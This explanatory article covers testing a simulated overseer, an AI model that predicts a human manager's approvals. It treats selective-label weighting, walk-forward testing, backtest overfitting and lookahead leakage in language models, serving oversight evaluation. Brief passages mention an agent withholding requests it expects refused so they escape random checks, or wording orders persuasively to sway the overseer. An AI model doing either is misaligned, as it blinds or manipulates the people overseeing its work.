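When the laboratory knows how likely each request was to reach the manager, it can correct for the selection by inverse probability weighting. Each answered request counts as 1 divided by its probability of getting an answer. If *N* is the number of requests and *π*<sub>i</sub> is that probability for request *i*, the estimated accuracy is

*Â* = (1/*N*) · Σ<sub>i answered</sub> **1**[*a*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub>] / *π*<sub>i</sub>,

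where **1**[*a*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub>] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the manager's foresight answer and 0 otherwise. A request with a one-in-ten chance of getting an answer counts ten times when it gets one, so on average it counts once.

Suppose the manager answers all 100 large requests and a random tenth of the 900 small ones. The model agrees with her on 60 of the large requests and on 81 of the 90 small ones she answers. Its raw score is 141 out of 190, or 74%. If each small request she answers is weighted by ten, the 81 agreements count as 810, and the estimate is (60 + 810)/1,000 = 87%. The raw score was too low because the large, difficult requests were more than half of those she answered but only a tenth of the total.

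The method works only if every request has some chance of getting an answer. In the log that deletes refusals, a refused request has no chance of appearing, so weighting the remaining requests cannot correct for its absence. The probabilities must also be correct. Most logs do not record them, so a tester has to estimate them from the recorded features, such as price and vendor. That works only if, among requests with the same recorded features, whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what the answer would have been.

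An assistant can easily break this condition, for example by forwarding an order because the vendor sounded evasive on a phone call that the file does not mention. The call would have affected the manager's answer too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem with judges who see more than the record shows. It offers exact estimates only if the recorded features account for the selection and every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. Without those assumptions, it can give only a range for certain measures of error.

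When some kinds of cases never get a label, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests adding labels on the assumption that consistent experts are probably right. Simulating an overseer requires only the weaker assumption that she will stay consistent. If the manager has refused fifty similar requests, she will probably refuse the next one, whether or not she should.

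### Why random consultation is different

In Christiano's coin-flip scheme, the laboratory sets the probability of a consultation, so it doesn't have to estimate it. An evasive vendor or a difficult question can't affect the coin flip. If every request has the same probability, all the weights are equal and the ordinary average is enough.

Equal probabilities can, however, yield too few answers about rare requests. At about one consultation a day, the laboratory needs more than a year to collect 400 answers, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. If prepayments to new vendors make up 1% of requests, only about four of those answers will concern them. The laboratory could consult the manager about these requests 25 times as often, collecting about 100 answers over the same period, and then give each of those answers one twenty-fifth of the usual weight.

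The coin has to cover every request, including those another part of the system would filter out. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that decides which actions an AI system carries out and then learns from the results. If the gate wrongly gives an action a low score, it blocks the action, so there is no result to correct the score. Choosing at random among actions above the gate's threshold doesn't help, because those below it are still never carried out. Every action needs some minimum probability of being carried out. An agent can cause the same problem if it stops submitting requests it expects the manager to refuse, because those requests never reach the coin flip.

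Giving every case a minimum probability of selection is much easier to accept when selection means asking a question than when it means taking an action. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to find out what they would do, but a laboratory can ask its manager about a terrible order without placing it.

Even when requests are selected at random, the overseer may not answer all of them. Suppose 400 requests are selected and she answers 300, leaving the difficult ones for later. If the model agrees with 85% of her answers, its accuracy on all 400 is between 64% and 89%. To weight her answers correctly, the laboratory needs to know both the probability that it asked her and the probability that she replied, but it knows only the first. Reminding her about the other 100 requests before their outcomes are known would improve the test more than randomly selecting requests more often.

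## How does walk-forward testing work, and where does it fail?

Even with dated files and a fair sample of the manager's answers, the laboratory has to decide which answers the model may learn from and which to keep back for the test. Traders face the same choice with past prices, and they usually let the calendar decide. In walk-forward testing, they repeatedly fit a model on the past and test it on the period that follows. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Pardo, who published on it in 1992 and 2008. For a simulated overseer it would work like this:

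1. Put the manager's answers in order of time and divide them into periods, such as months.
2. Fit the model on periods 1 to *k*. This includes choosing the prompt, the example decisions and the settings.
3. Freeze the model.
4. Let it predict every answer in period *k* + 1, and score the predictions.
5. Add period *k* + 1 to the training data, raise *k* by one, and go back to step 2.
6. When the periods run out, pool the scores.

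If the laboratory had a year of answers and fitted its first model on January to June, refitting every month would give it six models, each tested on a different month from July to December. The pooled score would therefore describe the refitting routine rather than any single model.

The training data can always start at period 1 (an anchored window), or old cases can drop out as new ones come in (a rolling window). *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) uses a rolling window. It fits a model on 1,000 trading days, validates it on the next 250, and tests it on the 250 after that.

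### How shuffling leaks the future

Machine-learning developers often use random cross-validation instead. They randomly split the cases into, say, five groups, fit a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for testing once. This works well when the order of the cases doesn't matter.

Suppose the manager receives ten prepayment requests each month. She approves all of them until a vendor's bankruptcy becomes public on April 30, then refuses every request after that.

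| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10 yes | 10 yes | 10 yes | 10 yes | 10 no |
| Walk-forward test of May | Train | Train | Train | Train | Test |
| One round of a shuffled test (on average) | 8 train, 2 test | 8 train, 2 test | 8 train, 2 test | 8 train, 2 test | 8 train, 2 test |

The walk-forward model was trained on 40 approvals and no refusals, so it probably gets all ten May requests wrong, as it would have in actual use. The shuffled model was trained on about eight of the May refusals. If the files are dated, it can learn that the manager refuses prepayments in May and predict the other two correctly. The shuffled test therefore hides how badly the model does when she changes her mind, which is when the laboratory most needs to know.

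### Purging and embargo

Sorting requests by date doesn't prevent all leakage, because the result of a request can arrive months later. Suppose the manager approves an order on January 12 and its result arrives on April 8. If the training record includes that result, a model tested on February requests was trained on information that nobody had in February.

Marcos López de Prado, a researcher and investment manager, described two remedies in a 2018 textbook. Purging removes training cases that overlap in time with the test cases, and an embargo removes training cases that come just after the test period. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) sets both periods at 21 days, about one business month.

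To apply purging to a simulated overseer, write *s* for the date of a request and *e* for the date of the latest information in its record, including the manager's answer. If the test period runs from *a* to *b*, the tester purges every training case with *s* ≤ *b* and *e* ≥ *a*. For a test on February requests, this gives:

| Date of request | Latest information in its record | What the tester does |
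|---|---|---|
| November 3 | December 10 | Trains on it |
| January 12 | April 8 | Purges it |
| January 20 | January 21 | Trains on it |
| March 5 | March 6 | Leaves it out under the embargo |
| April 20 | April 21 | Trains on it only if the method allows later data |

A plain walk-forward test never trains on later cases, so it needs no embargo after the test period. It can still leave a gap before the test. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) puts one between each training window and its test window, partly because trading rules that use recent prices would otherwise draw on the same days in both. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, test whether language models can predict share prices from news. They count a prediction only if its full horizon falls within its own period, and they skip the first five trading days of each evaluation period.

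Purging can discard cases that the developer of a simulated overseer could safely use. A trader can't end a case before its profit is known, because the profit is what the trader wants to predict. The manager's foresight answer, however, was complete on January 12, so the laboratory can keep that case and use the file as it stood at the end of January. Purging every order still awaiting delivery would remove many of the most recent cases, which probably resemble the test period most.

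### The best of a hundred prompts

Walk-forward testing controls which dates a model learns from, but it doesn't limit how many times the developer runs the test. If a developer puts forty prompts through a flawless walk-forward test and reports the highest score, that score can still be too high.

Suppose a model truly agrees with the manager 80% of the time. On 500 queries, the standard error of its score is

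√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. One score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the best of many scores is usually one that got lucky. If 100 prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. The developer will therefore see about 84.5% and get 80% in use.

| Prompts tried | Average overstatement by the best score |
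|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points |

Most of the damage occurs early in the search, so cutting the search from 100 prompts to 40 helps little. Quadrupling the number of queries would halve every figure in the table.

Real prompts are often small variations on one another and tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the overstatement. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 prompts scores about 2.2 points too high instead of 4.5. The prompts still share any luck in the choice of queries, so if the 500 queries happen to be easy, every score is too high.

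In finance, overfitting is easy to produce on purpose. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe a program that searches for the best monthly trading rule on randomly generated prices, where no rule has any real merit. They score each rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In their example, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on the prices that followed. They also warn that with five years of daily data, anyone who tries more than 45 variations is likely to find a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 by chance.

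### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the size of the search. Their method first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies would reach by luck:

*SR*<sub>0</sub> = √*V* · [(1 − *γ*) Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, *γ* is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 100 trials the expression in brackets is 2.53, close to the multiplier in the prompt example.

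The next step measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, *SR*, is above that level:

*DSR* = Φ( (*SR* − *SR*<sub>0</sub>) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*<sub>3</sub>*SR* + ¼(*γ*<sub>4</sub> − 1)*SR*²) ).

*T* is the number of returns, *γ*<sub>3</sub> measures how lopsided they are, and *γ*<sub>4</sub> measures how often they are extreme. The denominator makes the test stricter for strategies with occasional large losses. A result of 0.5 means the winner did exactly as well as we would expect the best of *N* to do by luck, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tried 901 rules for trading Pepsi shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best one had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, slightly worse than luck would predict.

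A developer can apply the same reasoning to a simulated overseer without using Sharpe ratios. If 100 independent prompts average 80% on the 500 queries and the best scores 84%, that score is no evidence that the best prompt is better than the others. A best score of 88% would be hard to explain by luck.

The correction works only if the developer counts every trial. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records each trial automatically while a language model searches for trading strategies. After 102 trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the luck threshold of 1.21. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, short of 0.95. On later data, its ordinary Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18, while holding all the shares over the same period had a ratio of 0.60.

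*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) mentions that it is difficult to know which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests. A developer who reads the model's mistakes and rewords the prompt has used the test set, even if the log shows only one new score.

A cleaner solution is to keep some data sealed until all the choices are final. Dehkordi and colleagues did this with share prices from January to July 2026, which their software released only after they had fixed their analysis plan. The correlation between their own model's readings and the day's price moves fell from 0.065 in the last validation quarter to 0.020 on the sealed data, which is too small to rule out chance. The market may have changed between the two periods, so selection may not explain the whole drop.

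None of this detects leakage. Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period, 51.5 in the later test period, and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. In the invented example of the reciter and the honest model, the reciter led by 15 points on hindsight answers. Subtracting 4.5 points for a search over 100 prompts would still leave it 10.5 points ahead.

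### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask whether choosing the best performer on past data helps at all. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the winner on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest:

*PBO* = Pr(winner's rank on the other data < median rank).

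For a developer with 100 prompts and 500 queries, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each query, in order of time, and a column for each prompt. Enter 1 where the prompt's prediction matches the manager's answer and 0 where it doesn't.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as ten blocks of 50 queries.
3. Take five of the blocks, find the prompt with the best score on them, and see how it ranks on the other five.
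4. Repeat this for all 252 ways of choosing five blocks out of ten.
5. Calculate the share of the 252 splits in which the winner landed in the bottom half.

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. In one example, they searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 and the PBO was 13%. It would have been hard to tell from the Sharpe ratios alone which rule was worthless, because they were so close.

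Because the PBO uses only ranks, a high value doesn't always indicate a problem. If all 100 prompts agree with the manager 80% of the time, the winner on one half of the data has an even chance of ranking in the bottom 50 on the other half. The PBO is then around 50%, even though the developer could use any of the prompts. A low value can also be misleading. In Gencay's search the PBO was 0.01 even though the winner's Sharpe ratio fell sharply, because most of the other strategies were losing money and the winner stayed ahead of them.

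Bailey and colleagues also say that their procedure can't tell whether a backtest used data that was unavailable at the time. A model that repeats leaked outcomes would beat models without leaked data on nearly every split of the hindsight answers and get a PBO close to zero.

### What happened to published predictors

The best evidence of how much performance fades after a search comes from academic finance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 characteristics that 80 studies had linked to later share returns. For most of these characteristics, they calculated the profit from buying the fifth of shares that the original study favored and betting against the opposite fifth.

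| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The study's original sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

Returns were an estimated 26% lower after the sample ended, and 58% lower after the study was published, than in the original sample. These estimates allow for differences between the predictors.

These declines have different causes. On average, 56 months passed between the end of a sample and publication, and few investors could have read the study during that time. The decline in that period came mostly from the fading of the luck that had helped the predictor stand out. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit for this effect, because some traders may have learned of the finding early. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors buying the favored shares after publication, which pushed up prices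 and left less profit for later buyers.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) make that explanation less certain in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns in the samples of published studies. After those samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return, and the mined ratios kept 51% even though they had no articles of their own to alert investors. But many of the mined ratios reflected the same themes as published work, so investors who had read about those themes may have traded away some of the ratios' profit too.

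The first decline corresponds to a prompt that won partly by luck, and the laboratory can measure it by testing the prompt on fresh answers. The second corresponds to people and agents reacting to the simulated overseer once it is in use. For example, an agent might learn to word its orders persuasively. A walk-forward test on last year's records can't detect these reactions, because the model wasn't making decisions last year.

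### One history or many

Walk-forward testing follows events only in the order they happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) objects that this validates a strategy in only one market situation. The laboratory has the same problem if its only bankruptcy happened in April. A model that does well on that year may just have suited that year's particular events.

López de Prado's answer is combinatorial purged cross-validation, which tests a model on many different selections of periods. If a year is divided into quarters, there are six ways to train on two quarters and test on the other two, and each quarter is a test period in three of them. The tester can join one result from each quarter to get three complete test histories of the year instead of one. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* tests on eight blocks out of ten, which gives 45 combinations and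 36 histories. Purging and embargo matter more in this method than in walk-forward testing because the training data can lie on both sides of a test period.

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a 2024 comparison in which this method reduced the risk of overfitting more than others did, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulations. The extra histories add less information than independent ones would, because all 36 reuse the same ten blocks. If the record contains only one bankruptcy, every history contains that same bankruptcy.

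For a simulated overseer, the combinatorial method also has the same problem as shuffling, because many of its models would be trained on the manager's refusals in May and tested on her answers from January. A three-week embargo wouldn't help, since she may keep her new policy for years. The method works better for comparing prompts that the developer wrote before the test and doesn't refit, because then no later answers enter the model. To estimate how a model fitted today will do next month, the laboratory still needs the walk-forward score.

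It could also collect histories from other managers. If the same procedure works for twenty of them, each with a different sequence of vendors, that is better evidence for the procedure than twenty rearrangements of one manager's year. It is weaker evidence about whether the model of this particular manager is accurate.

### What the calendar cannot fix

Step 3 freezes only what the developer added to the model. The underlying language model's training data may still include the April bankruptcy. Dehkordi and colleagues could not rule out this kind of leakage for any of their language models, because all of them came out after the test period had ended. They therefore planned a further test on news published after the models' release. Models trained only on text up to a certain date would avoid the need to wait for such news.

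The developer may also remember the test period. Bailey and colleagues point out that experienced researchers know how markets behaved in the years they hold back, and may use that knowledge without meaning to. Someone who lived through the missing reagent deliveries is likely to write a prompt that encourages caution about prepayment, even if every example in it dates from before January.

A walk-forward test looks normal even when the manager answered with hindsight. If she filled in all her answers for the year in one sitting the following January, the tester trains and tests the model on hindsight answers in every period. The purging rule gives a warning if the tester records when she answered, because every answer dates from after the last test period and the rule removes all the training data. But purging can't fix the test answers, which she also gave with hindsight.

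A change of manager makes the older answers much less useful. Suppose a new manager took over two months ago, after a year under the old one, and the number of requests each month stayed the same. An anchored window then contains one answer from the new manager for every six from the old one. A three-month rolling window contains two from the new manager for every one from the old, but far fewer answers in total.

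Pooling can hide such a change. If a model agrees with the manager 85% of the time in five test months and 55% in the sixth, and each month has the same number of queries, the pooled score is still 80%. The laboratory should therefore look at each period separately. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* requires a trading strategy to pass in a majority of its test periods and rejects it if even one is catastrophic.

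That requires enough answers in each period. At about one consultation a day, a month yields 30 answers, and a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 7.3 points. The laboratory could not tell a fall from 80% to 70% apart from chance. Investors have a similar shortage of data. By Gencay's calculation, it takes about eleven years of results to distinguish a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from luck. If the laboratory tests by quarter instead, the standard error drops to 4.2 points, but three months may pass before it notices that the manager has changed her mind. It has to ask her more questions to detect such changes sooner.

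## Do language models use outcomes they saw in training, even when told not to?

Splitting orders by date works for a model that learns only from those orders, but a language model may have read about the vendor's bankruptcy in training. It may not have retained that news, or the news may not affect its answer about the order. The tester could also tell the model to answer as if the date were January 12. Researchers have studied these possibilities mainly in finance and forecasting, where outcomes are easy to look up.

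### Asking the model what it remembers

In the June 2026 version of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan measure how strongly a model seems to remember an outcome, which they call its lookahead propensity (LAP). They tested Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, as follows:

1. Show the model a headline about a company and ask whether it is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Score the answer *S* as 1, 0 or −1.
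2. In a separate query, give the model only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the share price went up or down that day, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to each of the three answers, and calculate *LAP* = *P*(up) + *P*(down).
4. Test whether the headline scores predict returns better when *LAP* is high.
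5. Repeat the test on dates after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The recall question contains no news, so a confident "up" or "down" has to come from training. *LAP* measures whether the model gives a direction, not whether that direction is correct. The researchers therefore tested whether *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the next day's return. It did in the half of cases with higher *LAP*, but not in the other half.

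Kodak is their most striking example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date July 29, 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a tester showed this model the loan headline and it answered "good", the tester couldn't tell whether the answer came from the headline or from share price data seen in training.

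The fourth step uses a regression for the next day's return *r*:

*r* = *φS* + *η* · *LAP* + *δ*(*S* × *LAP*) + company and date effects + error.

The important number, *δ*, measures how much more strongly the headline score predicts returns when the model seems to remember the day. For headlines, *φ* was 0.141 and *δ* was 0.162. A score one step higher therefore went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when *LAP* was 0, and 0.303 points higher when *LAP* was 1.

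A second application used transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, to predict companies' investment spending two quarters later. The table also gives the *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) for *δ*. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more.

| | Headlines and returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
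| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Cases after the cutoff | 7,568 | 6,744 |
| Average *LAP* before the cutoff | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Increase in the score's predictive effect when *LAP* rises by one standard deviation | 32% | 12% |
| *t*-statistic for *δ* before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| *t*-statistic for *δ* after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

*LAP* fell almost to zero after the cutoff. It stayed below 0.0001 for every headline in 2024, which is good evidence that it measures something the model learned in training. *δ* was also no longer significant, but this is weaker evidence because *LAP* was so close to zero that it barely varied in the regression. In the investment data, the tiny remaining differences in the recalled direction still predicted spending (*t* = 2.98), so they may reflect differences between companies instead of memory.

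The headline scores predicted returns more strongly after the cutoff than before it. The model can therefore extract useful information from a headline even when the outcome was not in its training data. Comparing its overall performance before and after the cutoff would have missed the leakage.

### When a perfect memory passes the test

Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, points out that the test can miss the worst kind of leak. To see why, write the model's forecast as

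*F* = *μ* + *γLε*,

where *μ* is the best honest forecast, *ε* is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, *L* is how much of that surprise the model has memorized, and *γ* is how much of the memory gets into the forecast. The slope from a regression of the outcome on the forecast is

slope = (*σ*<sub>μ</sub>² + *γLσ*<sub>ε</sub>²) / (*σ*<sub>μ</sub>² + *γ*²*L*²*σ*<sub>ε</sub>²),

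where the two *σ*² terms are the variances of *μ* and *ε*. Suppose these are equal. With no leak the slope is 1, and if half of the surprise gets through, it rises to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. If all of it gets through, the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 2/2 = 1 again. A model that remembered some outcomes perfectly and others not at all would therefore show no difference between the two groups. The June version of the test excludes perfect transmission by assumption.

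Jingyu He also objects that the question used to test recall differs from the one used to get a forecast. A model may remember that Kodak's shares rose but not use that memory when it forecasts from the headline, or a headline may bring back a memory that a date alone does not. High *LAP* could also be a sign of a famous company or a crisis, where headlines may matter more. One suggested way to test the effect on the forecast itself is to hide the company's name and see whether the forecast moves away from the direction the model recalled.

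### Mixing up what people knew and when

A model can also misremember the past by mixing in later information. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. The model recalled American unemployment very well, but economic growth much less precisely. When asked for the government's first estimate of growth in a quarter, it gave answers best described as a mixture of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. If the first estimate was 2% and the revised one 4%, the model would tend to say about 2.7%.

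Orphanides showed how much data revisions can change a judgment of the Federal Reserve's decisions. A model simulating a policymaker from 1992 may have learned part of a revision that the policymaker had not seen, even if the model can't recall what happened next.

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the next quarter's growth affected the figures the model recalled, even when they told it not to use later data. They checked whether the model's errors were related to how far that growth differed from professional forecasts. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, growth one point above the forecast was associated with a recalled figure 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. The association appeared only when they controlled for the forecast and for current and past growth, and it disappeared when they pooled all the years from 1960 to 2024. They call the evidence preliminary.

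Their last test checked whether the model could identify what information was available on a given date, which it must do to follow a prompt such as "use only what was known on January 12". For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, they asked the model which month's figures had most recently come out for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, more than half of its answers about at least one indicator named a figure that was still unpublished. It more often made the opposite mistake of naming an old figure when a newer one was out. Encouraging the model to be less cautious improved its answers about construction spending but led it to name more unpublished figures for consumer prices.

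These experiments can show that a model's memory is contaminated, but not how much that memory helps its forecasts. A vague memory might even make a forecast worse. The laboratory would be safer putting the relevant January facts in the file than expecting the model to reconstruct them.

### Telling the model to forget

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether an instruction could give a model an earlier knowledge cutoff. It used 675 questions about facts, 303 about words whose meanings had changed, and 689 about events that later developments had altered. In one of the event questions, the model had to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics with a cutoff of 2018. The right answer was 2020, because the pandemic that delayed the games until 2021 had not yet happened.

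Averaged over three models, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the words, but for only 19.2% of the altered events. A model can therefore answer a direct question as if it lacked a piece of information and still use that information elsewhere. If a tester asks whether the reagent vendor is bankrupt as of January, the model might correctly answer "no" and then predict that the manager would refuse the order because of the bankruptcy.

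Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the altered events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%. But the questions had only two options, and a model succeeded if the instruction made it switch away from the answer that fit its real knowledge. A model can do this by working out which answer the tester wants, without setting its knowledge aside. It can also infer the answer from a regular pattern, such as the Olympics taking place every four years. A probability for an uncertain event is harder to reconstruct this way.

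In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use outcomes they saw in training even when told not to. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 were about events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest were about later events. The researchers told the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023. The models therefore had to act as if they didn't know the answers to the earlier questions, which the researchers call simulated ignorance, while they really didn't know the answers to the later ones.

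If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in their Brier scores. That share ranged from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a small vendor's bankruptcy may leak less than an election result, but a pandemic that disrupted every vendor could leak a great deal.

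Asking the models to write out their reasoning changed little. The gap was also larger for the three models trained specifically to reason:

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when they answered directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when they wrote out their reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Written reasoning with no reference to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The comparison covers only nine models, so other differences between them may explain the result. Still, it makes reasoning models' success on the Olympics-style questions less reassuring.

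A tester who read the models' reasoning would usually have found nothing wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. It mentioned that such ceasefires might happen 10% to 20% of the time, then gave a probability of 4%. That forecast is reasonable, but a model that had learned in training that there was no ceasefire might also give it. A single answer can't show whether a model used the outcome, so the researchers relied on scores across many questions.

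### Were the later questions just harder?

The models might have done worse on the later questions because those events were harder to predict. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. Those months came after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff, which Li and colleagues put at January 2025.

| Brier score (lower is better) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
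|---|---|---|
| Questions from late 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| Questions that came after each model's own cutoff | 0.23 | 0.21 |

If the late-2024 questions had been unusually easy or hard, both models would have been affected. But DeepSeek did much better on them than GPT-5.1, even though it did slightly worse when neither model could have seen the answers. Each model's errors also jumped at its own cutoff, which question difficulty could explain only if it changed at a different date for each model.

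Human forecasters provide another check. Their early predictions on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the first set of questions and 0.243 on the second, so people found the two sets about equally hard.

The late-2024 comparison involves only two models, and it can't show whether a model remembered the answer or remembered other news that made the answer likely. For a tester, both are leakage, because the instruction excluded everything after 2022.

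### Changing only the date

A tester who has only one model and wants to check particular cases can give it the same information twice with different dates, as Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) propose in *Fake Date Tests*. In one example, the prompt instructs the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, except the figures provided. It then lists American interest rates, growth and inflation and asks for the interest rate a year later. One version gives today's date as May 15, 2005, the figures' real date, and the other gives it as February 15, 2030.

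A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts for both versions. The researchers tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth. They used figures from 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed the test for all three variables, with especially large differences around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

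A model's explanation can easily mislead. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. Given these figures and the real date, DeepSeek often argued, plausibly, that weak growth was a greater danger than inflation and forecast a downturn, without mentioning the crisis. Given the same figures and a fake date, it treated inflation as the greater danger.

In a second version of the test, the instruction allows the models to use information up to the date of the forecast. The models failed this too, but here a difference between the forecasts may not come from knowledge of later outcomes. When the date given is May 2005, a model can legitimately use any training data about the economy up to then, while for 2030 it has only the three figures. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias.

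Context bias could affect a simulated overseer even if no outcome leaks. When the laboratory tests the model on last January's order, the model's training data may include a lot about laboratory budgets and the reagent market that winter. When the model handles a new order next year, it will lack similar background unless somebody supplies it. The test score could then be too high for reasons unrelated to the bankruptcy.

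A difference between the two versions may also come from sensitivity to the date itself. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the time of year. The researchers checked for this by comparing different future dates, and usually found much smaller differences than between real and fake dates. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model isn't using later information, because that information could influence both versions in the same way.

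### Telling the model what its answer is for

The wording of a prompt can also increase leakage without mentioning any outcome. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the business sentiment in earnings calls by large American companies from −1 to 1. Half of the prompts included an extra sentence stating that the rating would later help predict the company's monthly share return. The rating was supposed to describe the call, so its later use should not have affected it.

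They then calculated the profit from buying the fifth of companies with the highest ratings and betting against the fifth with the lowest:

| | Purpose not mentioned | Purpose mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly return before the model's cutoff | 1.069% | 1.552% |
| Monthly return after the cutoff | 2.239% | 2.269% |

Mentioning the purpose helped only when the model could have seen the later share prices. If mentioning it had made the model read the calls more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. The sample covers only 21 months before the cutoff and 15 after it, but the researchers found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5.

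Hinting at the purpose changed the ratings about as much as stating it in the prompt. The hint was a general question at the start of the conversation about whether sentiment scores predict share returns. Telling the model to audit its own rating for hindsight and correct it reduced the effect by about 45%.

GPT-5's written reasoning showed one leak. The task was to rate First Republic Bank for April 2023, just before the bank failed on May 1. When the prompt included a sentence about share returns, the model referred to the coming failure in its reasoning and rated the bank −0.55. Without that sentence, the model described the bank as cautiously optimistic and rated it 0.3.

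This experiment measures only the extra leakage from mentioning the purpose, so it cannot detect leakage that is equal under both prompts. A laboratory should still avoid telling a simulated manager that it will check how the orders turned out, because that could make the model rely more on the outcomes and less on what the manager would have said.

### From events to a manager's answers

All of these experiments concern events or economic data, such as share prices, investment and ceasefires. None involves predicting what a particular person would say, so the results apply to a simulated overseer only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for memory, since the model that predicts the manager's answer may have been trained on the same news as one that predicts share prices. It is less reliable for the effect on the score.

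Because remembering an outcome can lower a simulated manager's score against foresight answers, a tester who looks only for suspiciously high scores could miss the leak. It is better to check whether the model's answers move toward the outcomes, and a laboratory could adapt the tests to do that:

| What the laboratory does | Possible sign of leakage | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened to the vendor, without showing the order | The model names an outcome, and its predictions lean the same way | Famous vendors are easier to remember and to judge |
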